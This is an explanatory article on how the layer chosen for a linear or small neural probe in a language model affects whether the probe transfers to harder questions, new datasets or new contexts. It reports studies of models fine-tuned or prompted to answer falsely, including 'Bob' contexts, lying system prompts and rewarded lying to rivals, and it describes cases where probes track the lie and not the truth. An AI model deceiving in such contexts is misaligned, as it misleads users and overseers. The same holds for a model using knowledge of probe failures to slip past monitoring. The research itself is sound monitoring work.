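# Which layer to probe: how the location of a probe in a language model affects its transfer to new data

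## What is a probe, and what does it mean to choose its layer?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the input. In work on language models, the property is often whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether a user's request is harmful. Training changes only the probe, not the network. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

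Probes also have practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running on its public Gemini models. A probe adds almost no cost because Gemini already computes the activations to answer the request, whereas checking every request with a second model of similar strength could double the cost.

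Whoever builds a probe has to decide where in the network it reads. The largest part of that decision is the layer.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many probing studies, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers for the 70B model of the same family.

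A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and for one token it looks like this:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. $a_l$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and $m_l$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Elhage and colleagues count these two parts as separate layers inside one block, but in probing work "layer" normally means the whole block. The stream itself does no computing, so what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

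The vector $h_l$ at one token is called an activation vector, or activation. If each word and the full stop in "The city of Paris is in France." make one token, the sentence has 8 tokens. A model with 32 layers then produces 256 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or a little over a million numbers in total. A typical probe uses only one of these vectors.

Many studies read the vector at the full stop. Attention can move information from the whole sentence to that position. The full stop starts out as the same vector in every sentence, so any difference between two sentences at that token must have arrived through attention. Besides the layer, the choice of token and of component within the layer can also affect the result.

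Layer numbers are hard to compare between models. Layer 20 is in the middle third of Llama-3.1-8B (about layers 11 to 21), but only a quarter of the way up the 70B model, where the middle third is about layers 27 to 53. It therefore often helps to give depth as a fraction of all layers.

### How a linear probe produces a score

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts the general definition compactly: if $f_l(x)$ is the model's representation of input $x$ at layer $l$, a probing classifier is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to the property of interest. The simplest useful $g$ is linear:

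$$\text{score} = w \cdot h_l = w_1 h_{l,1} + w_2 h_{l,2} + \dots + w_{4096} h_{l,4096}$$

The weights $w$ have as many numbers as the activation, so they define a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Some probes also add a constant to the score. When the property is truth, researchers call $w$ a truth direction. Each layer needs its own $w$ because the same position in the vector may mean different things at layer 10 and layer 25.

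One way to find $w$ is logistic regression, which turns the score $s$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The penalty is $-\log p$ for each true example and $-\log(1-p)$ for each false one, and training adjusts $w$ to minimize the average penalty. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe can still overfit. With 4,096 weights, a linear probe can in general separate 4,000 training examples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore a poor measure of the probe, so researchers evaluate it on held-out examples. Most also add a term to the penalty that keeps the weights small.

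The other common method needs no optimisation. A difference-in-means probe takes the average activation of the true examples and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the training set held two true statements at (3, 1) and (5, 1) and two false ones at (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 1) for the true statements and (1, 3) for the false ones, and their difference is $w$ = (3, −2). A new statement at (3, 2) gets the score 3·3 − 2·2 = 5.

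Difference in means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, and a small example illustrates the reason. Suppose truth moves the activation along (1, 0), by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Suppose also that an unrelated feature, such as how formal the sentence is, moves it along (1, 1) by an amount $s$ that varies from sentence to sentence. A true statement then sits at (1 + $s$, $s$) and a false one at (−1 + $s$, $s$). Difference in means recovers the truth direction, (1, 0), but its scores also vary with $s$. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which cancels $s$ and separates the classes cleanly, though it is not the direction along which truth varies. Logistic regression is therefore more accurate on new data of the same kind. On different data, something else may move the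 second number, and subtracting it can then make the probe less accurate. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply a similar correction to their difference-in-means probe only when the test data match the training data.

A good score from either kind of probe shows that the information can be extracted at that layer, but Belinkov stresses that it does not show that the model uses the information.

### AUROC

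Most of the studies that compare layers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two classes gives 1.

Go back to the probe with $w$ = (3, −2) and give it four held-out statements:

| Statement | Activation | Score | Truth |
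| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 2) | 5 | true |
| B | (2, 2) | 2 | true |
| C | (1, 0) | 3 | false |
| D | (1, 3) | −3 | false |

Statements A and B are true and C and D are false, which makes four pairs of one true and one false statement. The probe scores A above both C and D, and B above D but below C. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The name comes from another way to calculate the same number. As a cut-off moves down through the scores, a curve plots the share of true statements above it against the share of false statements above it. Here the curve goes up to 0.5, across to 0.5, up to 1 and across to 1, so the area beneath it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that the two definitions always agree.

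Two properties of AUROC matter when a probe is applied to new data. First, an AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe still separates true from false, but with the sign reversed. If $w$ pointed the other way, every pair in the table would flip and the AUROC would be 0.25. A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 on new data separates true from false almost perfectly in the wrong order, whereas one with an AUROC of 0.5 does not separate them at all. Second, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves it at 0.75, but a cut-off fixed beforehand at 2.5 would then label everything true. A high AUROC on new data therefore means the probe ranks the new data well, but a monitor in use still needs a sensible cut-off.

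### Source data, target data and three kinds of shift

The source data are the labelled examples used to train a probe, and the target data are the different examples on which it has to work. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) formalizes the general problem. Inputs come from a source population and a target population, outcomes are visible only for some units in the source population, and the quantity of interest is the average error on the target population. Any systematic difference between the two populations is a distribution shift. Three kinds of shift are common for probes.

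**Difficulty.** The source questions are easy and the target questions are hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses several measures of difficulty, among them school grade and the number of reasoning steps. A grade-school maths problem counts as easy if it takes 2 or 3 steps and hard if it takes 6 to 11. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) ranks the examples in each dataset by difficulty and takes the easiest and hardest quarters. It ranks addition problems by the size of the smaller number.

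In a **domain** shift, the topic or the task changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's output is correct, and varies the shift in steps. A probe tested on one question-answering dataset may have been trained on a mix of other datasets, on a single other question-answering dataset, or only on a different task such as summarising news articles. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) moves between statements about which country a city is in and equations such as "37 + 15 = 52."

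**Context.** The question may stay the same while the surrounding text changes the model's behaviour. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, the error is to raise the first digit of the sum by one. They trained the probe on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, "this answer is correct" and "the model will call this answer correct" have the same labels, so the probe could learn to track either one. On Bob's prompts the labels differ, and a probe that tracks the model's coming output will score Bob's errors as true. Context can also shift in length. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, having left long prompts out of training because of the computing they require.

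Real applications often combine these shifts. The most demanding test in Mallen and colleagues' design trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and evaluates it on Bob's hard ones.

Probes are trained on source data and then applied to different target data because trustworthy labels often exist only for the source. Hard data are, as Hase and colleagues put it, "by definition difficult to label correctly". They cite evidence that people with or working towards a PhD can be wrong up to 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions. The same problem arises when the context shifts. It is easy to check whether a model told the truth about a simple sum, but impossible to collect a reliable sample of false answers to questions nobody can check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds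 its experiments around this situation, with a labelled easy set and an unlabelled hard set.

To measure a probe's success, researchers need "hard" questions whose answers are known. They hide the target labels while training the probe and use them only in the final test. Mallen and colleagues say that an experiment on questions human experts can't answer would leave them with nothing to measure against. Every published figure for transfer to harder questions therefore comes from questions that stand in for the ones experts can't answer.

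### The layer sweep

A layer sweep trains a separate probe at every layer and scores each one on held-out source examples and on the target data. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means running the source examples through the model, storing the activations at the chosen token after each of the 32 layers, and training 32 probes on the same labels. A sweep takes little compute because one run of the model per example supplies the activations for all the layers, and linear probes train quickly.

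Plotting the scores against layer number gives two curves. One shows the in-distribution score, measured on examples of the same kind as the training data, and the other shows the target score. The layer with the highest target score is the oracle layer.

The curves need not have the same shape, because a probe receives activations rather than text, and the activations change from layer to layer. At one layer, a change in the wording of the prompts may leave true and false activations separated along the direction the probe learned from the source data, while at another layer the same change may mix them together.

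Suppose a probe scores 0.96 in-distribution and 0.90 on the target data at layer 14, but 0.97 and 0.70 at layer 24 (these numbers are invented). Layer 24 is better in-distribution by 0.01. If the held-out set has only a hundred statements, using a different hundred would typically change a score of 0.97 by more than that. In that case the in-distribution scores barely help to choose between the two layers, yet choosing layer 24 lowers the score on the target data by 0.20. If the probe scored nearly 1 in-distribution at twenty layers in a row, those scores would give no basis for choosing among them.

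A published experiment shows both curves, so the oracle layer is easy to spot. Someone building a probe for real use can't draw the second curve, because it requires target labels, and they are transferring a probe because they lack those labels. Some experiments choose a layer using labels that would be missing in real use. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, fixed their layer by finding where one type of probe did best on the ordinary version of their maths dataset, which requires correct labels for the hard task.

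The same difficulty arises outside language models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a study of image classifiers that must work in unseen settings, allows selection on the test domain as a reference point but does not accept it as a valid way to benchmark a method. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) notes that settings are usually chosen on held-out source examples. For a probe, that means taking the peak of the in-distribution curve. Other rules use the same curve differently, for example by preferring the earliest layer that comes close to the peak. All of these rules use the in-distribution curve to infer where the peak lies on new data, where the curve is unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that any such inference rests on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

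## Do middle-layer probes carry over to harder questions and to contexts where the model answers falsely?

Middle-layer probes mostly carried over in the experiment that tests this question most directly. Mallen and colleagues, whose Alice and Bob models are described above, trained probes only on questions that a model answered correctly, then applied them to questions that the same model answered falsely. Probes in the middle layers usually still separated true from false, while some in later layers followed the model's answer instead.

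The study is part of research on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world even when its output is untrustworthy.

### Models that answer falsely on cue

When a model gives a false answer, its activations may still contain the right one, but an outsider normally can't tell whether they do. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose errors they controlled. They fine-tuned eight base models on 12 datasets and called the results "quirky" models. The base models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and six sizes of Pythia (an open family from the research group EleutherAI), from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Five of the datasets are arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The others cover capital cities, the hemisphere a city lies in, city populations,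 authors, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

Every dataset pairs Alice's correct rule with a faulty one for Bob, which stays the same from question to question. In the addition data, where Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, his answer to 34 + 25 is 69 instead of 59, and three proposed answers would get these labels:

| Proposed answer | Correct label (Alice) | Bob's label |
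| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 + 25 = 59 | true | false |
| 34 + 25 = 69 | false | true |
| 34 + 25 = 58 | false | false |

Bob is right about the last one. The two rules also agree on some questions in the other datasets, so a model that follows Bob's rule perfectly still answers some questions correctly. On Bob's hard questions, the models' own answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing and far from the 0 of a perfectly reversed ranking.

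Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty for selecting its easiest and hardest quarters. In the population data, the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob thinks a given city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and questions about smaller cities count as harder.

### Truth, or the answer the model is about to give

Let $t(q)$ be the truth about question $q$ and $o(q, c)$ be the model's answer in context $c$. Bob's prompts can show which of the two a probe has learned, but Alice's can't, because the truth and the model's answer nearly always agree on her prompts.

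Transfer is **context-independent** if the probe's score on Bob's prompts still tracks $t(q)$, and **context-dependent** if the score instead tracks $o(q, \text{Bob})$, the answer the model is about to give. For "34 + 25 = 69" in one of Bob's prompts, a context-independent probe gives a low score and a context-dependent probe gives a high one.

Mallen and colleagues measured three transfers:

| Source data | Target data | What changes | Can the test tell truth from the coming answer? |
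| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Bob | context | yes |
| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | difficulty | no |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | context and difficulty | yes |

The last row is the one closest to the intended use.

### The curves from the first layer to the last

Mallen and colleagues plotted transfer against depth, and the curves divide roughly into early, middle and later layers. Early-layer probes pick up little information about the answer in any of the tests. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts track the truth on Bob's. At later layers, some probes still track the truth, but others follow the model's output, so their AUROC against the truth falls. Mallen and colleagues write that probes "usually" show what the model knows independently of what it outputs, "especially in middle layers".

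Later work supports the early part of the curve. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) lists probe accuracy by layer for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 42 layers, under prompts that ask for truthful, neutral or deceptive answers. Through layer 10, a quarter of the way up, accuracy stays between 48% and 53.4% for both logistic regression and a second linear method under all three kinds of prompt, which is near chance and leaves nothing to transfer.

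EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a blog post by the group behind the quirky models, gives a rougher view across the model's layers. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the quirky datasets again and plotted its activations at layers 1, 16 and 28 (out of 32) along the directions in which they vary most. On the population data, the layer-1 activations form clear clusters, but these don't correspond to true versus false, easy versus hard, or Alice versus Bob. At layer 16 all three distinctions are visible. Alice and Bob separate along the direction of greatest variation, and easy and hard questions separate along the next. At layer 28 the clusters are further apart.

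In the sentiment data, by contrast, true and false examples separate at layer 16 but Alice's and Bob's do not, and even by layer 28 the two speakers separate only slightly. This is what one would expect where a middle-layer probe transfers well, because the activations already distinguish true from false and changing the speaker has hardly moved them. However, a plot of a few directions can miss a great deal, and EleutherAI did not train truth probes here.

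### How much of the gap the probes close

An AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions is difficult to judge alone. If the model itself only manages 0.80 when it is trying to be right (that is, on Alice's prompts), 0.79 is nearly perfect elicitation. Mallen and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untruthful}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{truthful}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untruthful}}}$$

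The untruthful and truthful AUROCs measure how well the model's own answers match the truth in Bob's and Alice's contexts, respectively. A probe scores 0 if it does no better than the model's answers in Bob's context and 1 if it does as well as those in Alice's.

Their best method for the hardest transfer gives

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76$$

The published figure is 75%, which differs from the result here because the three inputs are already rounded. When only the context changed, from Alice to Bob, the same method recovered 89% of the gap.

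That method is logistic regression on contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each possible answer attached, and the probe uses the activations of both versions. Because only the answer differs, much of what the versions share, such as the topic and the wording, matters less.

PGR can be negative. A probe with an AUROC of 0.40 on Bob's hard questions would have a PGR of (0.40 − 0.53) / 0.34, or about −0.38, which means it does worse than the model's own answers to those questions. PGR is also unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a model that never properly learned Bob's rule. A probe with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. At an AUROC of 0.79, it ranks the false example above the true one in 21% of pairs, compared with 13% for the model's own answers to Alice's hard questions.

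### Is the layer effect about difficulty or about context?

Difficulty alone doesn't explain much of the loss in transfer, despite the drop from 89% to 75%. When Mallen and colleagues stayed with Alice and moved only from easy questions to hard ones, the probes' performance fell only a little.

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion about difficulty with other models and datasets. Testing on hard examples, they measured the gain from supervision with easy examples as a share of the gain from supervision with hard examples, both relative to no supervision. For ARC, a set of school science questions, the share was 0.96 to 1.00 under three different measures of difficulty. It was 0.79 ± 0.60 for the maths problems of GSM8K and 0.72 ± 0.93 for StrategyQA, whose questions take several reasoning steps. These margins are too wide to support conclusions from the difference between 0.72 and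 0.96.

More importantly for the choice of layer, moving from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones can't reveal that a probe has learned to predict the model's answer instead of the truth. A late-layer probe of this kind does about as well on Alice's hard questions as the model does. Its error appears only when the answer and the truth differ, which happens in Bob's context. So the drop in performance at later layers, where it occurs, is mostly due to the change in context. A layer sweep that changes only difficulty could show late layers doing as well as middle ones without testing how they do when the model answers falsely.

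It is still unclear why a probe does worse when the questions get harder and the context also changes. One possibility is that the probe's direction is slightly off and the error matters more on hard questions, where the model is less sure and the true and false activations lie closer together. Another is that the datasets' hard questions differ from the easy ones in more than difficulty. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that in their version of the science dataset, SciQ, over 99% of the easy examples were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". In the population data, all of Alice's easy examples they checked were true and none of her hard ones were. A probe trained on such easy examples gets almost no false ones, so its errors on the hard set would have little to do with difficulty. Johnston and colleagues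 used modified versions of the datasets, so the original splits may be less lopsided.

### Models that lie because of a prompt or a reward

The effect also appears in models without the Alice and Bob fine-tuning and without any change in difficulty, though not always at the same depth. This is expected if context produces the effect.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, to make Llama-2-70B-chat either answer true-or-false questions honestly or lie. Its probes read the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel parts into which each layer's attention is split, at the last token of the prompt. When probes trained under one system prompt were tested under the other, a fair number in the early-middle layers reached about 90% accuracy. After roughly layer 23, many fell as low as 10%, which on a two-way question means their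 predictions were mostly reversed. The probes trained under the honest prompt and those trained under the lying prompt also learned almost the same directions before layer 23 and roughly opposite ones after it.

Layer 23 of 80 is 29% of the way through the model, so the reversal is already under way when the middle third begins, whereas in the quirky models the middle layers were safe. The model here is much larger, lies because of instructions instead of fine-tuning, and is probed at single heads instead of the residual stream. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results. "Use the middle layers" is therefore a less reliable rule than the quirky results alone would suggest.

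*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely, some because they were instructed to and others because reinforcement learning rewarded it. In the main comparison, the model answered falsely in every rival trial. Some probes fitted only on the ally trials ranked the rival trials in the wrong order, as a context-dependent probe would.

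It also gives a neat account of what the reversal means. In a context where the model always answers falsely, the truth label and the answer label are exact opposites. Every true example is one the model calls false, and the other way round. Each pair that a probe ranks correctly by the truth label it therefore ranks wrongly by the answer label, and so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

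When the model always answers falsely, the labels for truth and for the model's answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two sum to one. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.10 for truth has an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's answer. This holds for any score, so measuring both only checks the code. The AUROC for truth is enough to show whether a probe tracks truth (near 1) or the model's answer (near 0). In the quirky data the two AUROCs don't sum to one, because Bob is sometimes right.

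*The Truth Was Never Gone* fixes this by training the probe on both contexts, with truth labels for each. A direction that tracks the model's answer then gets the rival examples wrong during training, so training steers the probe away from that direction. For one Gemma-2-9B variant, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.165 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both had 1.000. The mixed probe also had more training examples, 700 against roughly 350, but a shortage of data doesn't explain why the ally-only probe mostly ranked true and false in the wrong order.

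The builders of a real monitor can use this remedy only if they have some questions on which the model answers falsely and people can check the truth. Such questions are easy to find with Bob, since anyone can label his simple sums. If a model lies only about things nobody can check, there are no such questions, and a probe trained in honest contexts has to generalize without them. Choosing a middle layer is then one of the few things that can help.

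### A good score on the source data says little about transfer

Mallen and colleagues found that for supervised probes, meaning those trained on truth labels, in-distribution AUROC poorly predicted AUROC after transfer. In-distribution scores are therefore a poor guide for a builder who lacks Bob's labels and wants to choose the supervised probe that will transfer best.

For two unsupervised methods it predicted transfer well. Both use contrast pairs and no labels. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, looks for a direction whose probabilities behave like those of a statement and its negation. If $p^+$ is the probability the probe gives to one version of the question and $p^-$ the probability it gives to the other, CCS minimizes

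$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when the probe is confident. Without it, a probe that gave 0.5 for everything would be a perfect solution. The other method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC), takes the differences between the two versions of each pair and uses the direction in which these differences vary most.

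Source scores are a better guide to transfer for unsupervised probes than for supervised ones, probably because the unsupervised scores vary more. Nearly every supervised probe scores high on the source data at any layer where the information exists, so the scores differ too little to show which probes will transfer. An unsupervised method sometimes finds truth and sometimes finds another feature that satisfies the same conditions, such as the sentiment of a text. When it finds the wrong feature, it also scores low on the source data, which is a sign that it will transfer poorly. The best transfer in the study still came from logistic regression with labels.

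Mallen and colleagues read each probe at the earliest informative layer, the first whose source score comes close to the best, because the source scores of supervised probes predict transfer so poorly. This layer tends to come before those where probes start to follow the model's output.

### What later users of the quirky models found

Later work on these models concerns a related problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which means using a model's activations to detect when it has switched to an abnormal way of answering. The detector learns what the model's activations on Alice's easy questions look like and flags any that look different, without needing the right answers.

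Mallen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for detecting Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the task was partly too easy, because all normal prompts contained "Alice" and a detector could succeed by checking whether that word was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detector on names that were not in its training data. Detection got worse on nearly every dataset, often much worse.

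The original detector used the outputs of probes trained at each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. EleutherAI had expected the exact name to have little effect on these probes, but they were sensitive to it. Nobody in this line of work repeated the truth probes' transfer from Alice to Bob with varied names, so it is unknown how much the 89% depends on this one pair of names.

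Detection worked best outside the middle layers. The simplest activation-based detector measures how far an activation lies from the average of the normal ones, relative to their usual spread. Its best layer is listed as layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 in Mistral-7B for dataset after dataset. Both models have 32 layers, so layer 10 is just below the middle third and layer 25 is well above it. Llama's detectors were also much worse outside arithmetic. On the hemisphere data, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.616 in Llama at layer 10 and 0.796 in Mistral at layer 25, while on addition it reached 1.000 in both.

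EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* traced most of this to how far apart the two contexts lie at a given layer. It measured the squared distance between Alice's average activation and Bob's, divided by the total variance:

$$S_i = \frac{(\mu_i^{\text{Alice}} - \mu_i^{\text{Bob}})^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_i)}$$

Here $i$ is the layer, and the trace of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ is the total variance across the activation's dimensions. Across models, datasets and layers, the detector works better when $S_i$ is larger. Llama had less separation than Mistral. It had also learned Bob's rules less thoroughly outside arithmetic, and on three datasets (SciQ, hemisphere and sentence inference) at least one of the two characters did not behave as intended.

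Separation between speakers should hurt a truth probe, because the more a change of speaker moves the activations at a layer, the more it can disturb a direction learned from Alice alone. If that is right, truth probes would work well at the layers where anomaly detectors struggle. Someone could test this on the same models with existing data, but EleutherAI has not done so; it set aside its anomaly detection work after these results.

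### Limits of the quirky evidence

Bob is a character created by fine-tuning, with one simple rule per dataset and one word that triggers it. Some of the rules make the experiment easier than it should be. To raise the first digit of a sum by one, for example, a model most likely computes the real sum first, so the truth has to be present in the middle layers. A model that has learned a false belief, or that goes straight to a convenient answer, need not compute the truth at any layer, and if it doesn't, a probe can't recover it.

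The measures of difficulty are also weak. An addition problem takes more steps when the smaller of its two numbers is larger, but in the population data a question counts as hard because the city is small. Plots of Mistral's layer 16 suggest that city size may be one of the main differences between easy and hard population questions at that layer.

The eight base models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 12 billion parameters, and the lack of larger models is the hardest gap to fill by argument. A later result is discouraging. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) followed truth directions through long conversations and found that statements represented as factual early on can later be represented as non-factual, and the reverse. This happened in several model families and appeared more dramatic in larger models. It is unclear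 whether the model's representation of the facts changes or the activations reflect a role it is playing at that moment. Either way, a direction fitted at the start of a conversation can have the wrong sign by the end, even if the prompt contains no "Bob".

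## Do middle-layer probes carry over to other datasets and tasks?

Middle-layer probes usually carry over better than final-layer probes, but often not well enough to be useful. The experiments with Alice and Bob changed the speaker and the difficulty but kept the task the same. People who build probes often face a bigger change, such as training a probe on trivia and then using it to spot mistakes in medical answers or news summaries.

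The 2024 forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* made an early comparison across datasets, using about 1,500 linear truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat. The probes covered eight fitting methods, 18 training datasets and ten of the model's 40 layers. The author tested every probe on every dataset and divided its accuracy by that of the best probe trained directly on that dataset. Probes at layer 9 or below did poorly. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy, and the top performer, a difference-in-means probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8%. This measure is lenient, because if the best probe on a two-way question is right 80% of the time, flipping a coin recovers 62.5%. The author also found layer 21 by comparing scores on the target datasets, which makes it an oracle layer.

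### How ProbeDrift moves the training data away from the test data

Stacey and colleagues built a more controlled test, ProbeDrift, and used it to train over 2,000 of their probes of answer correctness. The test questions come from six datasets. Answers average about two words in SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (questions within a conversation), and about 37 words in PubmedQA (biomedical questions) and the news summary datasets XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

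Every probe learns from exactly 1,800 examples, but their origin changes. For TriviaQA, the five settings look like this:

| Setting | Training examples |
| --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 1,800 other TriviaQA questions |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions from MedQUAD |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
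| One dataset, other task | 1,800 summaries of chat conversations from SamSum |

The main probe is SAPLMA, a small nonlinear neural network designed by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input is the activation averaged over all the answer's tokens, which transferred better than the activation at the last token alone.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

ProbeDrift's labels are degrees of correctness between 0 and 1, which an automatic scorer called AlignScore assigns by comparing each answer with a reference. AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so Stacey and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. The idea is to discard answers one by one, starting with those the probe trusts least, and to follow the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe makes that average climb quickly. The area under the resulting curve then goes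 on a scale between random discarding and ideal discarding:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose the four statements from the AUROC example are four answers, two right and two wrong. Ranked from most to least trusted by the probe, they are right, wrong, right, wrong. The average correctness is 0.5 with all four answers, 0.667 after discarding the least trusted one, 0.5 after discarding two and 1 after discarding three. The mean of these values is 0.667. The ideal order gives 0.5, 0.667, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792, and discarding at random gives 0.5 on average. The PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

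PRR is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for a random one. A negative PRR means that discarding answers by the ranking leaves worse answers than discarding them at random. The ranking with a PRR of 0.57 had an AUROC of 0.75, so 0.57 is better than it looks to a reader used to AUROC.

### Middle against final layers

These are the results for the three short-answer datasets, averaged:

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
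| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B, final layer | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In Llama, a probe on the final layer scores 0.09 lower than one on the middle layer in-distribution, 0.20 lower in the leave-one-out setting, and 0.49 lower when trained only on several summarisation datasets. The gap in Gemma is often smaller. It is 0.24 when the probe is trained only on several summarisation datasets, but 0.02 in-distribution and 0.01 leave-one-out, so someone who ran only the last two tests would reasonably conclude that the layer makes no difference.

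Stacey and colleagues also ran a layer sweep on a smaller version of the benchmark (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA). For Llama-3.1-8B, where the middle layer is layer 16, it gave these scores:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
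| Several datasets, other task | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

From layer 12 to the last layer, in-distribution scores stay between 0.51 and 0.59. When the probe is trained on another task, scores at the same layers range from 0.30 down to −0.10. So the choice of layer barely affects scores on source data but matters much more on target data. Most of the six models in the sweep had a similar curve.

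Layers 12 and 16 are both in the middle third but transfer differently, which gives less support to the advice to use the middle layers. Layer 16 is ahead by only 0.01 in-distribution, but by 0.15 leave-one-out and by 0.12 with training on another task. Choosing the layer with the best in-distribution score would have picked layer 16 here, but the margin is too small to rely on.

### How solid the gap is

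Nearly all of these figures come from a single random seed, and the choice of seed matters more as the test data differ more from the training data. Stacey and colleagues repeated some runs with five seeds. On the smaller benchmark, the middle-layer probe trained on other tasks averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.30 in the sweep.

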